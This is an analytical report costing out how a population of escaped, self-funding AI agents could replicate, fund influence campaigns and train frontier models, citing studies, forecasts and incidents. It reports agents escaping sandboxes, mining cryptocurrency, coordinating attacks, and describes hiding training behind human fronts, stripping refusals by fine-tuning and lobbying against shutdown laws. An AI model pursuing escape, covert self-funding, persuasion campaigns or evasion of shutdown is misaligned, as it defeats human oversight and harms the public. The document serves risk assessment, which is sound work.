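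Such a population would spread slowly. Anthropic estimates that Gemma would need between 71 and 150 hours to set itself up on a new group of boxes, because it writes out its reasoning at only 0.39 tokens a second. Tom's Hardware calculates that even the faster Qwen3.5-9B would need about 6,300 agent-years of work to infect two million devices, though the copies would share that work. If the number of Gemma copies doubled every 71 to 150 hours and none were lost, one copy would become 133,000 in 17 doublings, or between 7 and 15 weeks.

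It would lose a lot, though. Mirai, an earlier piece of malware, infected household devices. When internet providers quarantined infected customers, 92% of infections disappeared within 14 days, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026). Without any notification, 74% still disappeared. If the daily rate was constant, about 16% and 9% of the remaining infections disappeared each day.

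A model split across 15 boxes stops working if any one of them drops out. Even at the lower loss rate, a group of 15 has about a 1.4% chance of staying intact for the 71 hours that Gemma takes to make its next copy. The population would need many spare boxes, and time to reload parts of the model onto them. A model small enough for one box would avoid this problem but would be less capable.

### A minimum population for growth

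So far, each copy has succeeded or failed on its own. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, ask what happens if copies help each other. They borrow an idea from ecology called the strong Allee effect, in which a species that depends on cooperation dies out below a certain population and grows above it. Their equation is:

τ dN/dt = N [κ p(N) − μ]

N is the number of agents, and τ is the average duration of an attempt to add more. If the attempt succeeds, the population gains κ new agents for each existing one. The chance of success is p(N), and μ is the fraction of agents lost during the attempt. The equation is equivalent to the formula with losses, with κp(N)/τ in place of s/K and μ/τ in place of the loss rate. It includes no prices because Crawley and Tanaka are considering hacking more than renting.

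If agents work alone, the chance of success doesn't depend on N. The population grows if each agent's chance is greater than μ/κ and shrinks if it is smaller, regardless of its size. If they pool their discoveries, a larger population succeeds more often:

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref)(N/N_ref)^(−β)

N_ref is the size of a tested group, and p_ref is its success rate. The exponent β measures how much cooperation helps, since each doubling of the population multiplies the chance of failure by 2^(−β). Growth begins when p(N) exceeds μ/κ.

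In the paper's example, a group of 16 agents succeeds 10% of the time, needs a success rate of 20% to replace its losses, and has a β of 0.035. It would die out. The minimum population for growth is:

16 × (0.9 / 0.8)^(1/0.035) ≈ 463

A laboratory could therefore test 16 agents, see them fail to sustain themselves, and wrongly conclude that 1,000 of the same agents would fail too. Crawley and Tanaka propose increasing the number of agents gradually in controlled tests.

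The figure of 463 is only an illustration, and it is very sensitive to β. Doubling β to 0.07 lowers the minimum to about 86, and halving it raises the minimum to about 13,400. Nobody has measured β for this task, and the published data on groups of agents doing cybersecurity work stop at 16 agents. The minimum is nearly as sensitive to small changes in losses. If losses rose by a quarter, so that the group needed a success rate of 25%, the minimum would rise from 463 to about 2,900.

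In the model, a population that passes the minimum grows forever because κ stays constant. This ignores possible shortages of vulnerable machines, stolen passwords or chips, and, for a self-funding population, customers. Crawley and Tanaka acknowledge this and suggest letting κ vary with N. If there are 100,000 usable machines, κ falls in proportion to the share already taken, and the other numbers are unchanged, a population that starts above about 480 grows to roughly 36,000 and then stops, with most of the machines still free.

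The loss fraction μ is also constant, although a larger population is probably easier to detect. If μ rose with the population N, growth would stop sooner. The equation is more useful as a warning about small tests than as a forecast.

### The forecast for November 2026

The Rogue Replication Timeline, a scenario Ånestrand wrote in May 2025, forecasts that about 100,000 rogue AIs will be operating by November 2026 and that 70% of them will be earning money.

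Nothing on that scale is publicly known. Scripps News reported that Anthropic had not yet seen a full rogue replicator when it published its TV-box study in October 2026. Lautier wrote in *Votre boîtier TV premier prix, futur nid à virus IA ?* that nobody had yet observed even one AI worm in the wild.

Smaller incidents have occurred, though none is known to have left behind a population of self-funding agents. Scientists linked to Alibaba reported in December 2025 that an experimental agent had escaped its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. In 2026, agents at OpenAI set up a message board to share vulnerabilities and coordinate attacks on outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during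 testing* (2026) explains that models Anthropic was testing also broke into real systems. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside partner had left them connected. These are serious failures of control, and the OpenAI agents cooperated much as Crawley and Tanaka fear.

If 100,000 rogue AIs worked around the clock on K3.1 Pro, they would use about a third as many tokens as all the agents on OpenRouter combined. They would be harder to notice if they ran smaller models or worked less.

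The 70,000 earners would be harder to explain. Even at the cheap rental rate of $183 a month each, they would have to earn a total of about $12.8 million a month just to cover inference. That is about 170 times the measured value of the agent services in AgentMarketIndex's 30-day count. They could be earning the money elsewhere, including through crime, but some of the people paying them would probably have discovered by now that they were paying AIs.

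The forecast also required very fast growth. A population would have to grow by about 90% a month after losses to go from one copy to 100,000 in the 18 months after May 2025, so each copy would have to pay for another in about five weeks. If people had released 1,000 copies at the start, 29% a month would have been enough. That is close to the growth rate in the invented example, but it still depends on the average copy making a healthy profit.

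The timing in Ånestrand's forecast looks more accurate for what AIs can do than for how many there will be. By May 2026, open-weight models could break into easy targets and copy themselves, which few people would have expected from the results of a year earlier. Palisade predicts the first AI worm in the wild within 12 months, according to Lautier. A worm that runs on stolen machines doesn't need to earn anything, so its population could eventually reach 100,000 with hardly any copies making money.

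## Influence campaigns: from the Internet Research Agency to AI-written propaganda

The third cost is the cost of an influence campaign, a covert effort to change what people believe or how they vote. Unlike a population of self-funding AIs, such campaigns have existed for years, and court cases and leaks have revealed some of their costs. The best-documented costs are those of the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg whose staff posed as Americans online before and after the 2016 US presidential election.

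### What the Internet Research Agency spent

The agency was part of a larger Russian operation called Project Lakhta, which the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin funded through his catering and consulting companies. By September 2016, the agency's monthly budget for the project had passed $1.25 million, according to the US indictment reprinted in BBC's *Russia-Trump inquiry*. According to *Criminal Complaint* (Holt, 2018), in which an FBI agent worked out yearly totals from the chief accountant's records, Project Lakhta spent about $12 million in 2016 and $12.2 million in 2017, and its proposed budgets from January 2016 to June 2018 came to more than $35 million.

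Much of that money went on campaigns in Russia, Ukraine and the European Union, and some went on rent and rubbish collection. The American part cost far less. The Russian newspaper RBC put it at about $2.3 million over roughly two years, as summarised in Mother Jones' *Russian Journalists Just Published a Bombshell Investigation About a Kremlin-Linked “Troll Factory”* (2017). Salaries for a US desk of up to 90 people cost about $1 million a year. Advertising cost about $120,000 over the whole period, and another $80,000 went to about 100 American activists who organised 40 protests.

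Salaries therefore made up nearly 90% of the cost, and possibly more. Meduza's *Russian journalists publish massive investigation into St. Petersburg troll factory’s U.S. operations* (2017) reports pay of $1,400 to $2,100 a month, which for 90 people would be $1.5 million to $2.3 million a year. The activists cost much less, an average of $800 each or $2,000 per protest, and didn't know they were working for Russians. The agency had first tested the idea in 2015 by promising New Yorkers a free hot dog at a certain place, and people came, although there were no hot dogs.

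In *The Tactics & Tropes of the Internet Research Agency*, DiResta, Shaffer and colleagues analysed data that social media companies had given to the US Senate. They counted about 6 million original tweets, 116,000 Instagram posts, 61,500 Facebook posts and 1,100 YouTube videos by the agency. The companies estimated that this material reached 126 million people on Facebook, at least 20 million on Instagram and 1.4 million on Twitter.

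These numbers don't give a reliable price per post. Dividing the US desk's $2.3 million by all 6.2 million items gives 37 cents each, but the data cover a longer period than RBC's budget. RBC found that the desk published just over 1,000 items a week at the height of the campaign, which works out at nearly $20 each in salaries. Reach is uncertain too. The Instagram posts drew 187 million likes and comments, but DiResta and colleagues warn that some may have come from click farms, businesses that sell fake engagement.

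### Later campaigns

The Social Design Agency (SDA), a Russian public relations firm, has run campaigns against Western support for Ukraine under the supervision of the Russian presidential administration. According to *Leaked Files from Putin's Troll Factory* (Laine and Morozova, 2024), SDA had eight "commentators" and a bot farm operator, and claimed 33.9 million comments in the first four months of 2024. That is about 280,000 a day, so if the comments existed, software must have posted nearly all of them.

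SDA also had to buy advertising to reach people. CheckFirst's *Influence by Design* (2025) estimates from leaked screenshots and earlier monitoring that, after the EU sanctioned SDA in July 2023, SDA's advertisements earned Meta at least $338,000 in the EU and drew just over 123,000 clicks. That is roughly $2.75 per click, and a click shows only that someone opened a page.

SDA's measures of success were weak. In one document, it counted a German project as successful if the far-right AfD polled at 20%. A party can reach 20% for many reasons, and a contractor that wants its contract renewed has no incentive to investigate them.

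Some of SDA's most visible work needed people on site. In September 2025, operatives left pigs' heads outside nine mosques and cultural centres in and around Paris. Six people had travelled there for the job, and a Serbian court later convicted three men over the attacks. *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal ‘Cognitive Strikes’ on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026) describes a leaked internal report that ends with a long list of the resulting news stories.

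Influence campaigns can pay far more for credible commentators than for staff. In September 2024, US prosecutors alleged that employees of the Russian state broadcaster RT had secretly sent nearly $10 million to Tenet Media, a Tennessee company that hired established American commentators. One commentator's contract was worth $400,000 a month. Tenet's videos had about 16 million views on YouTube, many from people who already followed the commentators, so the funding came to roughly 60 cents per view.

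Romania's 2024 presidential election seems to be the strongest example of a cheap influence campaign that worked. Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider who declared no campaign spending, won the first round in November with about 23% of the vote. The government then declassified intelligence documents describing one TikTok user who had paid $381,000 in a month to accounts promoting him. The Constitutional Court annulled the election.

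The $381,000 works out to about 18 cents for each of Georgescu's 2.1 million votes, but nobody has shown how many of those people voted for him because of TikTok. It is also less clear than it first seemed who was behind the help. The Romanian news site Snoop reported that the National Liberal Party, a rival of Georgescu's, had paid for an influencer campaign that ended up promoting him. The case is good evidence that a few hundred thousand dollars can buy a lot of visibility in a mid-sized country, but much weaker evidence of how much a vote costs.

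### A 2026 budget for the same output

Influence campaigns have four main costs: producing material, obtaining accounts, getting the material in front of people, and paying locals to do things in person. AI mostly affects the cost of producing material. Micah Musser modelled this in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023) and found that a very reliable language model could cut the cost of writing by up to 70%. Even a model that produced usable drafts only a quarter of the time could save money, because checking a draft takes a person less time than writing one.

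Accounts were already cheap. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which University of Cambridge researchers launched in December 2025, tracks what sellers charge to verify a new account by phone. The average price was about 26 cents with an American number, 10 cents with a British one and almost $5 with a Japanese one. A newly verified account has no followers, though, and the platform may soon remove it.

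At these prices, producing the Internet Research Agency's output today would cost a population of AIs roughly $270,000 over two years. Ninety people working 40 hours each put in 3,600 hours a week, about as many as 22 copies running around the clock, and a copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $511 a month from Moonshot. To produce all 6.2 million items in two years, each copy would have to write about 16 an hour, which is well within its capacity.

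The other assumptions are:

- 10 cents for the artwork of each Facebook or Instagram post and $50 for each video
- 4,072 accounts, the number in the Senate data, all replaced every month at 26 cents each
- the same advertising and activists as in RBC's figures, with 40% added for inflation

| Part of the bill | US desk over two years, in 2026 dollars | AI version over two years |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and running accounts | $2.8 million | $270,000 |
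| Images and videos | Included above | $73,000 |
| Accounts | Part of "other" | $25,000 |
| Advertising | $168,000 | $168,000 |
| Local activists | $112,000 | $112,000 |
| Other | $140,000 | – |
| Total | $3.2 million | $648,000 |

The AI version costs about a fifth as much. Spending on advertising and activists rises from 9% of the total to 43%, because AI does little to reduce it. If people still checked the drafts and the campaign saved only Musser's figure of 70% on staff, the total would be about $1.2 million. Cheaper models would reduce the first line further, but the campaign would cost $378,000 even if the writing were free.

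A population of AIs could afford this early in its growth. In the earlier example, where each copy has a surplus of $500 a month, 54 copies could pay for the whole campaign. A population that started with one copy and lost none would reach that size in about 18 months. Paying for all of Project Lakhta at its September 2016 rate would take the surplus of 2,500 copies.

### What OpenAI found in October 2026

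People who run real influence campaigns have had good language models for several years, so we can check this budget against how they work. On October 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned ChatGPT accounts behind two campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. People did much of the important work in both campaigns.

The Russian operators ran a front organisation in Latin America, the Social Research Center, through an invented person called Mia Clark. Local employees interviewed experts and wrote reports for it, apparently in good faith. OpenAI found that these employees had produced most of the centre's original content, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says It Shut Down Russian, Iranian Propaganda Networks Using ChatGPT* (2026). The operators used ChatGPT to make some fake material, but mostly to write reports to their superiors.

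One of those reports described what may be the widest-reaching operation OpenAI has found. The operators wrote that they had posed as an education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet confirmed that one such event took place. KIOS's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) recounts that, after a Polish news report about the event, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering Poland.

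OpenAI rated the campaign Category 5 on the six-level Breakout Scale, which measures how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. This was the highest rating it had ever given. But the operators' reports are poor evidence of what else they achieved. They had also asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could falsely take credit for, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation attempt*.

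The Iranian campaign relied more on AI. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish articles and pitch them to editors. Most of the articles were about the war between the United States and Iran. About a dozen small and medium-sized outlets published almost 100 of them between July 2025 and October 2026. The operators also generated batches of political comments for social media, but OpenAI found little evidence that many people engaged with the comments, according to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*.

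Across the campaigns, stories placed in established outlets seem to have reached more people than fake social media accounts did. Earlier cases fit this pattern. OpenAI (2025) reported that a Russian operation's AI newsreader averaged about 5,100 views per YouTube video, with no sign that anyone had shared the videos or cited them in the media. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) announced a ban on accounts from Russia that had promoted the International Burke Institute, which describes itself as an expert community based in Israel. Most of the campaign's posts had few views, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*.

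Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, had made the same point two years earlier. He told Michigan Public (2024) that AI could help a campaign produce more material and better translations, but that distribution remained the main difficulty.

These cases may not be representative, because OpenAI can see only campaigns that use its own models, and it catches only some of those. The Russian operators helped expose themselves by using ChatGPT to write internal reports. A population of AI agents running an open-weight model on its own chips would leave no such record with a model developer, so the most capable AI campaigns could be missing from the evidence. They would still need an audience, though, and researchers and journalists usually notice a campaign when it tries to reach one.

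### Does exposure change minds?

Neither the indictment nor the FBI complaint alleges that the Internet Research Agency changed the result of an election. The best direct test of the agency's effect is *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency Foreign Influence Campaign on Twitter in the 2016 US Election* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023). The researchers surveyed nearly 1,500 American Twitter users several times during 2016 and matched their answers to posts from the accounts they followed, so they could compare changes in each person's views with that person's likely exposure to the agency's posts.

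One percent of users accounted for 70% of exposure to the Russian accounts, and most of the exposure was among people who already identified strongly as Republicans. In the last month of the campaign, the average user could have seen about four posts a day from Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

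The campaign may still have had an effect. The study covers only Twitter, where the agency reached far fewer people than on Facebook or Instagram, and a survey of this size could miss an effect of a fraction of a percentage point. The study also doesn't cover the emails that Russian military intelligence stole from Democrats and leaked, which received far more news coverage. But the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that millions of posts must have changed a great many votes.

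Unlike a tweet, AI can also argue with one person at length. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. Conversations changed opinions more than reading a message did, and over a third of the effect remained a month later. Extra training for persuasion raised a model's effect by up to 51%, considerably more than tailoring arguments to the individual did. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

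*Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested AI persuasion in elections. Before the 2024 US election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect earlier research had found for campaign advertisements. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the shift was about 10 points. All these models are now old, and current ones may well be more persuasive.

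But the participants had agreed to take part and were paid. A campaign would have to get strangers to start a political conversation with a chatbot and stay for several minutes. A conversation that uses 20,000 tokens of input and 3,000 of output costs about 7 cents at Moonshot's prices for K3.1 Pro. At SDA's $2.75 per click, attracting one visitor costs about 40 times as much. If one visitor in 20 stays to talk, each conversation costs about $55, nearly all of it for advertising.

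Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) made a more careful estimate in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*. They combined experiments on more than 10,000 people with the cost of getting voters to engage, and estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot, compared with about $100 by traditional methods. The saving is real but far smaller than the fall in the price of text. They also found that traditional methods were much easier to scale, because few people will seek out a chatbot to argue with.

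### What a given budget buys

Political persuasion is also a crowded market. In 2017, Facebook told Congress that the Clinton and Trump campaigns had together spent $81 million on Facebook ads, while the Internet Research Agency had spent about $46,000 before election day. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in US politics, estimated that the 2024 federal elections cost nearly $16 billion and that federal lobbying that year cost about $4.4 billion. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that favours light regulation of AI, started in 2025 with over $100 million.

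A budget of $1 billion a year would be large but not overwhelming in the United States. It is about 6% of what the 2024 elections cost and a little under a quarter of annual federal lobbying spending. In a country the size of Romania, it would far exceed ordinary campaign spending and be much harder to hide.

The table shows what each of three budgets would buy if spent entirely on one thing. Posts cost 6 cents each, which is the AI version's total cost for writing, images, videos and accounts divided by its 6.2 million items. Clicks cost what SDA paid, and the last column uses the range from Chen, Kalla and colleagues.

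| Budget | Output: posts | Reach: clicks on advertisements | Changed behaviour: voters persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 1.7 million | 36,000 | 1,400–2,100 |
| $12 million | 200 million | 4.4 million | 162,000–250,000 |
| $1 billion | 17 billion | 364 million | 14–21 million |

The first column is fairly reliable but means little on its own, since most of the posts would have hardly any readers. The second depends on platforms continuing to accept the advertisements and on prices not rising as the campaign buys more. The third is the least certain, because it counts a change of mind in an experiment as a changed vote, leaves out spending by opponents, and extends the estimate far beyond any tested scale. The bottom right-hand figure is best read as an upper limit.

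Even so, $12 million could matter in a close race. About 78,000 votes in three states decided the 2016 US presidential election, and at these prices persuading that many people would cost between $3.7 million and $5.8 million. But the influence campaign would have to find persuadable voters in the right states, and legal campaigns with hundreds of times as much money were already trying to do that.

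Prices per voter are less useful when the target is a small group. The Peruvian school event may have reached very few people directly, but it drew a response from a member of the European Parliament. If a population of AIs wanted to delay a law on shutting down rogue agents, it might target a few dozen legislators and the journalists they read. Such a campaign could cost very little, and nobody has measured how often campaigns like this succeed.

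## A frontier training run

The fourth cost, training a new frontier model, is by far the largest. Published figures range from a few million dollars to many billions, mostly because they count different things.

### The final run

The number that companies and journalists usually quote is the cost of the final run, in which thousands of chips work together for weeks or months to set the parameters of the model that the company will release:

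cost of final run = number of chips × hours × hourly price per chip

The best-known example is the $5.6 million that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 for training its V3 model. DeepSeek used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for a little under two months, or about 2.8 million chip-hours, and assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek stated in its technical report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but many people took it as the full cost of building such a model. Buying the chips alone would have cost about $60 million, at roughly $30,000 each.

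Frontier runs are now far larger. According to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026), OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for 90 to 120 days, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion. That cost is an outside estimate and assumes a price of $2.50 to $3.50 per chip per hour. At the $5 assumed earlier for a population that rents its chips, the same run would cost between $1.1 billion and $1.4 billion, somewhat more than the round budget of $1 billion a year.

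Some very good models have cost much less. Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 3.7 cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, in a statement that Willison (2025) posted. But the price of the most expensive run keeps rising. In a 2024 study of 45 frontier models, Epoch AI found that the cost of the final run was growing 2.4-fold a year. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, uses Epoch's data up to July 2026 and finds a roughly tenfold rise since GPT-4 in 2023, which is about a doubling every year. (Both sources charge a run only for electricity and its share of the hardware's working life, so their dollar figures are lower than a tenant would pay.)

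Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expects the next big training run to use 400,000 chips. If that run took as long as GPT-6 Astra's and each chip cost the same per hour, the run would cost $2.2 billion to $4 billion.

### What the final run leaves out

Before a final run, a company trains many small models to test ideas, generates artificial training data, and sometimes trains a large model that it never releases. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared the cost of final runs with three companies' total spending on computing for research and development.

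| Company | Period | R&D computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The shares are uncertain, especially for MiniMax, where a single video model may account for about 40% of the spending on final runs. Still, final runs made up less than half of the computing bill at all three companies. If the same range of shares applied to a final run costing $500 million to $1 billion, the full computing bill would be between $2 billion and $10 billion.

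AI companies have expenses besides computing. Of Anthropic's $12.65 billion in operating expenses in 2025, $7.33 billion went on computing and infrastructure and the other $5.3 billion on staff, marketing and everything else, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). Data can be expensive too. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

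A population of AIs could avoid some of these costs. Its copies would do the staff's work, and it presumably wouldn't pay authors. It could also save on experiments by learning from what leading companies had already tried. Denain and Wu checked their data for this saving, which should let a company that follows others spend more of its computing on final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai doesn't, so the evidence is inconclusive.

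The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai show that $1 billion a year is enough to run a respectable AI laboratory. That is more than four times what Z.ai spent on R&D computing in a year. But both companies publish most of their models, so a population of agents that spent its money this way would mostly be paying for models it could download instead.

### What Anthropic earns and spends

The most detailed evidence of what it takes to stay at the frontier comes from Anthropic's filings with US regulators before it sold shares to the public. Its revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $16.96 billion in the third, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). In the third quarter it therefore took in about $5.7 billion a month, more than the $5 billion that the hypothetical population of 167,000 copies in the earlier example took in over a year.

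Even so, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, partly because of a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, 2026). Without that charge, it would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue.

Running the models was profitable despite the loss. According to calculations in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026 after the cost of serving customers, and 66 cents after also subtracting partner fees and marketing. That left nearly $11 billion from revenue of $16.3 billion. Anthropic then spent at least $5.9 billion, or about $1 billion a month, on computing for training, research and internal use.

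A population of AI agents with $1 billion a year to spend could use its whole annual budget to match Anthropic's research computing for about one month at the rate of the first half of 2026, and for less time at the current rate. Anthropic's total computing bill reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and is growing about fourfold a year.

Anthropic's spending commitments are larger still, at about $895 billion, nearly all of it for computing, equipment leases and data centres. The contracts run for up to ten years, but about $70 billion is due within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic can sign such contracts because investors trust it with so much money. The blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that it had raised $141 billion by the end of June and still had about $131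 billion of it.

These figures are good evidence that AI can earn a great deal of money, but weaker evidence that a self-funding population could. Anthropic sells access to models that nobody else has, often to large companies that want a supplier they can hold legally responsible. Two customers provided nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025. A population running an open-weight model would be selling work that anyone could get by downloading the same model. Anthropic also spends almost all of its income, one of the largest legitimate AI incomes in the world, on remaining competitive.

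### Why money might not be enough

Even if a population saved the $1.1 billion to $1.4 billion for a final run, it would still need about 100,000 chips in the right place.

Copies of an agent can run on chips scattered around the world because each copy works independently. The chips in a training run, however, must constantly exchange results because they all adjust the same set of parameters, and slow connections leave expensive chips idle. Large companies can spread a run over several sites, but they connect the sites with very fast dedicated links. A few thousand small rentals under false names might work well for running copies but would be nearly useless for training a frontier model.

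Few data centres are big enough for the next big training run. Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking of the largest AI data centres put SpaceX's Colossus 2 first among those in operation, with an estimated 946 megawatts for its computers. Infobae's figures for Nvidia's GB200 racks imply that, before cooling, 100,000 chips would need about 194 megawatts and 400,000 would need about 778. The next big run, at 400,000 chips, would therefore need more than four-fifths of the power for Colossus 2's computers.

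A smaller cluster could do the same training by running for longer, but chips and training methods improve so quickly that a run that starts later can overtake one that takes too long. Epoch AI estimates that the longest sensible run is about nine months. Training GPT-6 Astra over nine months would still take 33,000 to 44,000 chips.

This budget would not cover building a site. Epoch estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion up front. Renting that much capacity costs $10 billion to $13 billion a year, according to Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*.

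The world has plenty of chips, but other customers have already booked most of the best new ones. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the total stock passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had only about 1.7 million. Anthropic usually reserves capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but still ran short in the third quarter and had to buy $5 billion of short-term computing at much higher prices. A shortage of fast memory limits how many more chips the industry can make.

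Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes that a lack of money is unlikely to be the first thing that holds back the leading AI companies, partly because they can borrow, sell shares and sign ten-year leases. Agents without a legal identity would probably have to pay in advance, and a data center owner with well-known companies waiting to rent would have little reason to risk accepting them as tenants.

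### Hiding and improving at the same time

A run of this size is also hard to hide. In *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI*, Alexey Turchin argues that an escaped AI has to hide, improve itself, and gather resources such as money, computing power and allies, and that these aims conflict. A large training run makes the AI easier to find, but without one it has no advantage over other AIs. Gathering resources also attracts attention and takes effort away from self-improvement.

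An escaped AI could alternate between hiding and training. Turchin responds that this takes time, and that competing AI projects with unlimited access to chips would continue in the meantime. Turchin compares a rogue AI to an AI startup that must also conceal its owners and goals.

One reader replied that secret training runs are easy, since nobody outside knows any details of the runs at Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines and many smaller companies. Turchin agreed but added that the data centres presumably know who their customers are.

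I̶t seems to me

 that both are partly right. A company can keep the details of a run secret, but its landlord, chip supplier and electricity company still know that it exists. So a rogue AI would need a convincing front more than it would need an invisible cluster. Human allies might provide one by founding what looked like an ordinary AI startup. That would bring back some of the dependence on people that self-funding was supposed to remove, and the allies could change their minds or talk to the police.

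### Fine-tuning and distillation

A population that can't afford a frontier run can still improve a model that someone else has trained. Fine-tuning means continuing the training of a finished model on a much smaller set of examples. The computing it takes is roughly:

calculations = 6 × parameters used per token × tokens of training data

Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion parameters per token, so fine-tuning it on a billion tokens takes about 6.2 × 10^20 calculations. A GB300 chip can do about 2.5 × 10^15 calculations a second at its peak. At a fifth of that speed, the job takes about 350 chip-hours, which cost roughly $1,700 at $5 an hour. Adjusting all 2.8 trillion parameters would take around 160 chips just to provide enough memory, but a common shortcut is to leave the original parameters unchanged and train a small set of additional ones, which takes far fewer chips.

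For that price, fine-tuning can change a model's habits, remove most of its refusals and make it more familiar with a particular field. It could probably restore some of the hacking knowledge that Moonshot left out of K3.1 Pro. It won't make the model much more capable in general.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked, can improve a narrow skill more. Suppose K3.1 Pro makes 100,000 attempts at a type of job, each an hour long. The attempts cost about $25,000 at 25 cents an hour, and training on the 10 billion new tokens they contain costs another $17,000. The hard part is finding 100,000 realistic tasks with results that a program can check. Automatic checking works better for code than for persuading a customer to pay.

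Distillation means training one model on a better model's answers. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose, as Denain and Wu mention. At 2,000 tokens per answer and $50 per million tokens, the price of Claude Fable 5's output, 13 million answers would cost $1.3 million. Training K3.1 Pro on them would add about $45,000.

That is much cheaper than a frontier run, but the student usually performs worse than its teacher, and it can only learn from a model that already exists. The teacher's owner can also notice millions of suspicious requests and close the accounts.

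| Route | Approximate cost | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Downloading the next open-weight model | Almost nothing | A general improvement, a few months behind the frontier |
| Fine-tuning on a billion tokens | $1,700 | Different habits, more knowledge of one field |
| Reinforcement learning on 100,000 one-hour tasks | $42,000 | More skill in one line of work |
| Distillation from 13 million answers | $1.3 million | Some of the teacher's abilities |
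| R&D computing at MiniMax or Z.ai | $141 million to $216 million a year | A model of the kind those companies usually publish |
| A final run like GPT-6 Astra's, on rented chips | $1.1 billion to $1.4 billion | A frontier model, if the experiments are already done |
| A frontier run with its experiments | $2 billion to $10 billion | A frontier model |

The prices for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation each cover one successful attempt. Even if nine in ten attempts failed, all three would cost less than $15 million.

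### Karnofsky's several hundred million copies

Training and running a model use the same kind of chips, and training takes far more computing than running one copy. In 2022, Holden Karnofsky used this to argue that AIs could overpower humanity even if each was no cleverer than a person. Whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same amount of computing to run several hundred million copies of it for a year.

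Karnofsky took the numbers from a report by Ajeya Cotra on how much computing such an AI might need, assuming that it arrived around 2036. Training takes 10^30 calculations, and running one copy takes 10^14 a second:

10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds ≈ 317 million years

That is enough to run about 300 million copies for a year each, equal to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. They could earn money, rent more chips and look for ways to run more copies on each. Karnofsky concluded that a group of this size with human-level skills would threaten civilisation if its members worked together against people, even if none was superintelligent.

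Today's training runs are much smaller than Karnofsky assumed. The first model that Epoch AI estimated took over 10^26 calculations to train was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. GPT-6 Astra's run probably took between 6 and 8 times 10^26, if its chips were about as fast as GB300s and achieved 30% of their peak speed. That is less than a thousandth of Karnofsky's figure.

Running a copy also takes less computation than Karnofsky assumed. In the earlier example, a copy of K3.1 Pro processes about 28 new tokens a second. This takes about 6 × 10^12 calculations a second, a seventeenth of Karnofsky's figure. But chips achieve a much smaller share of their peak speed when they run agents than when they train a model, so dividing the training run's calculations per second by this figure would overstate the number of copies the same chips could run.

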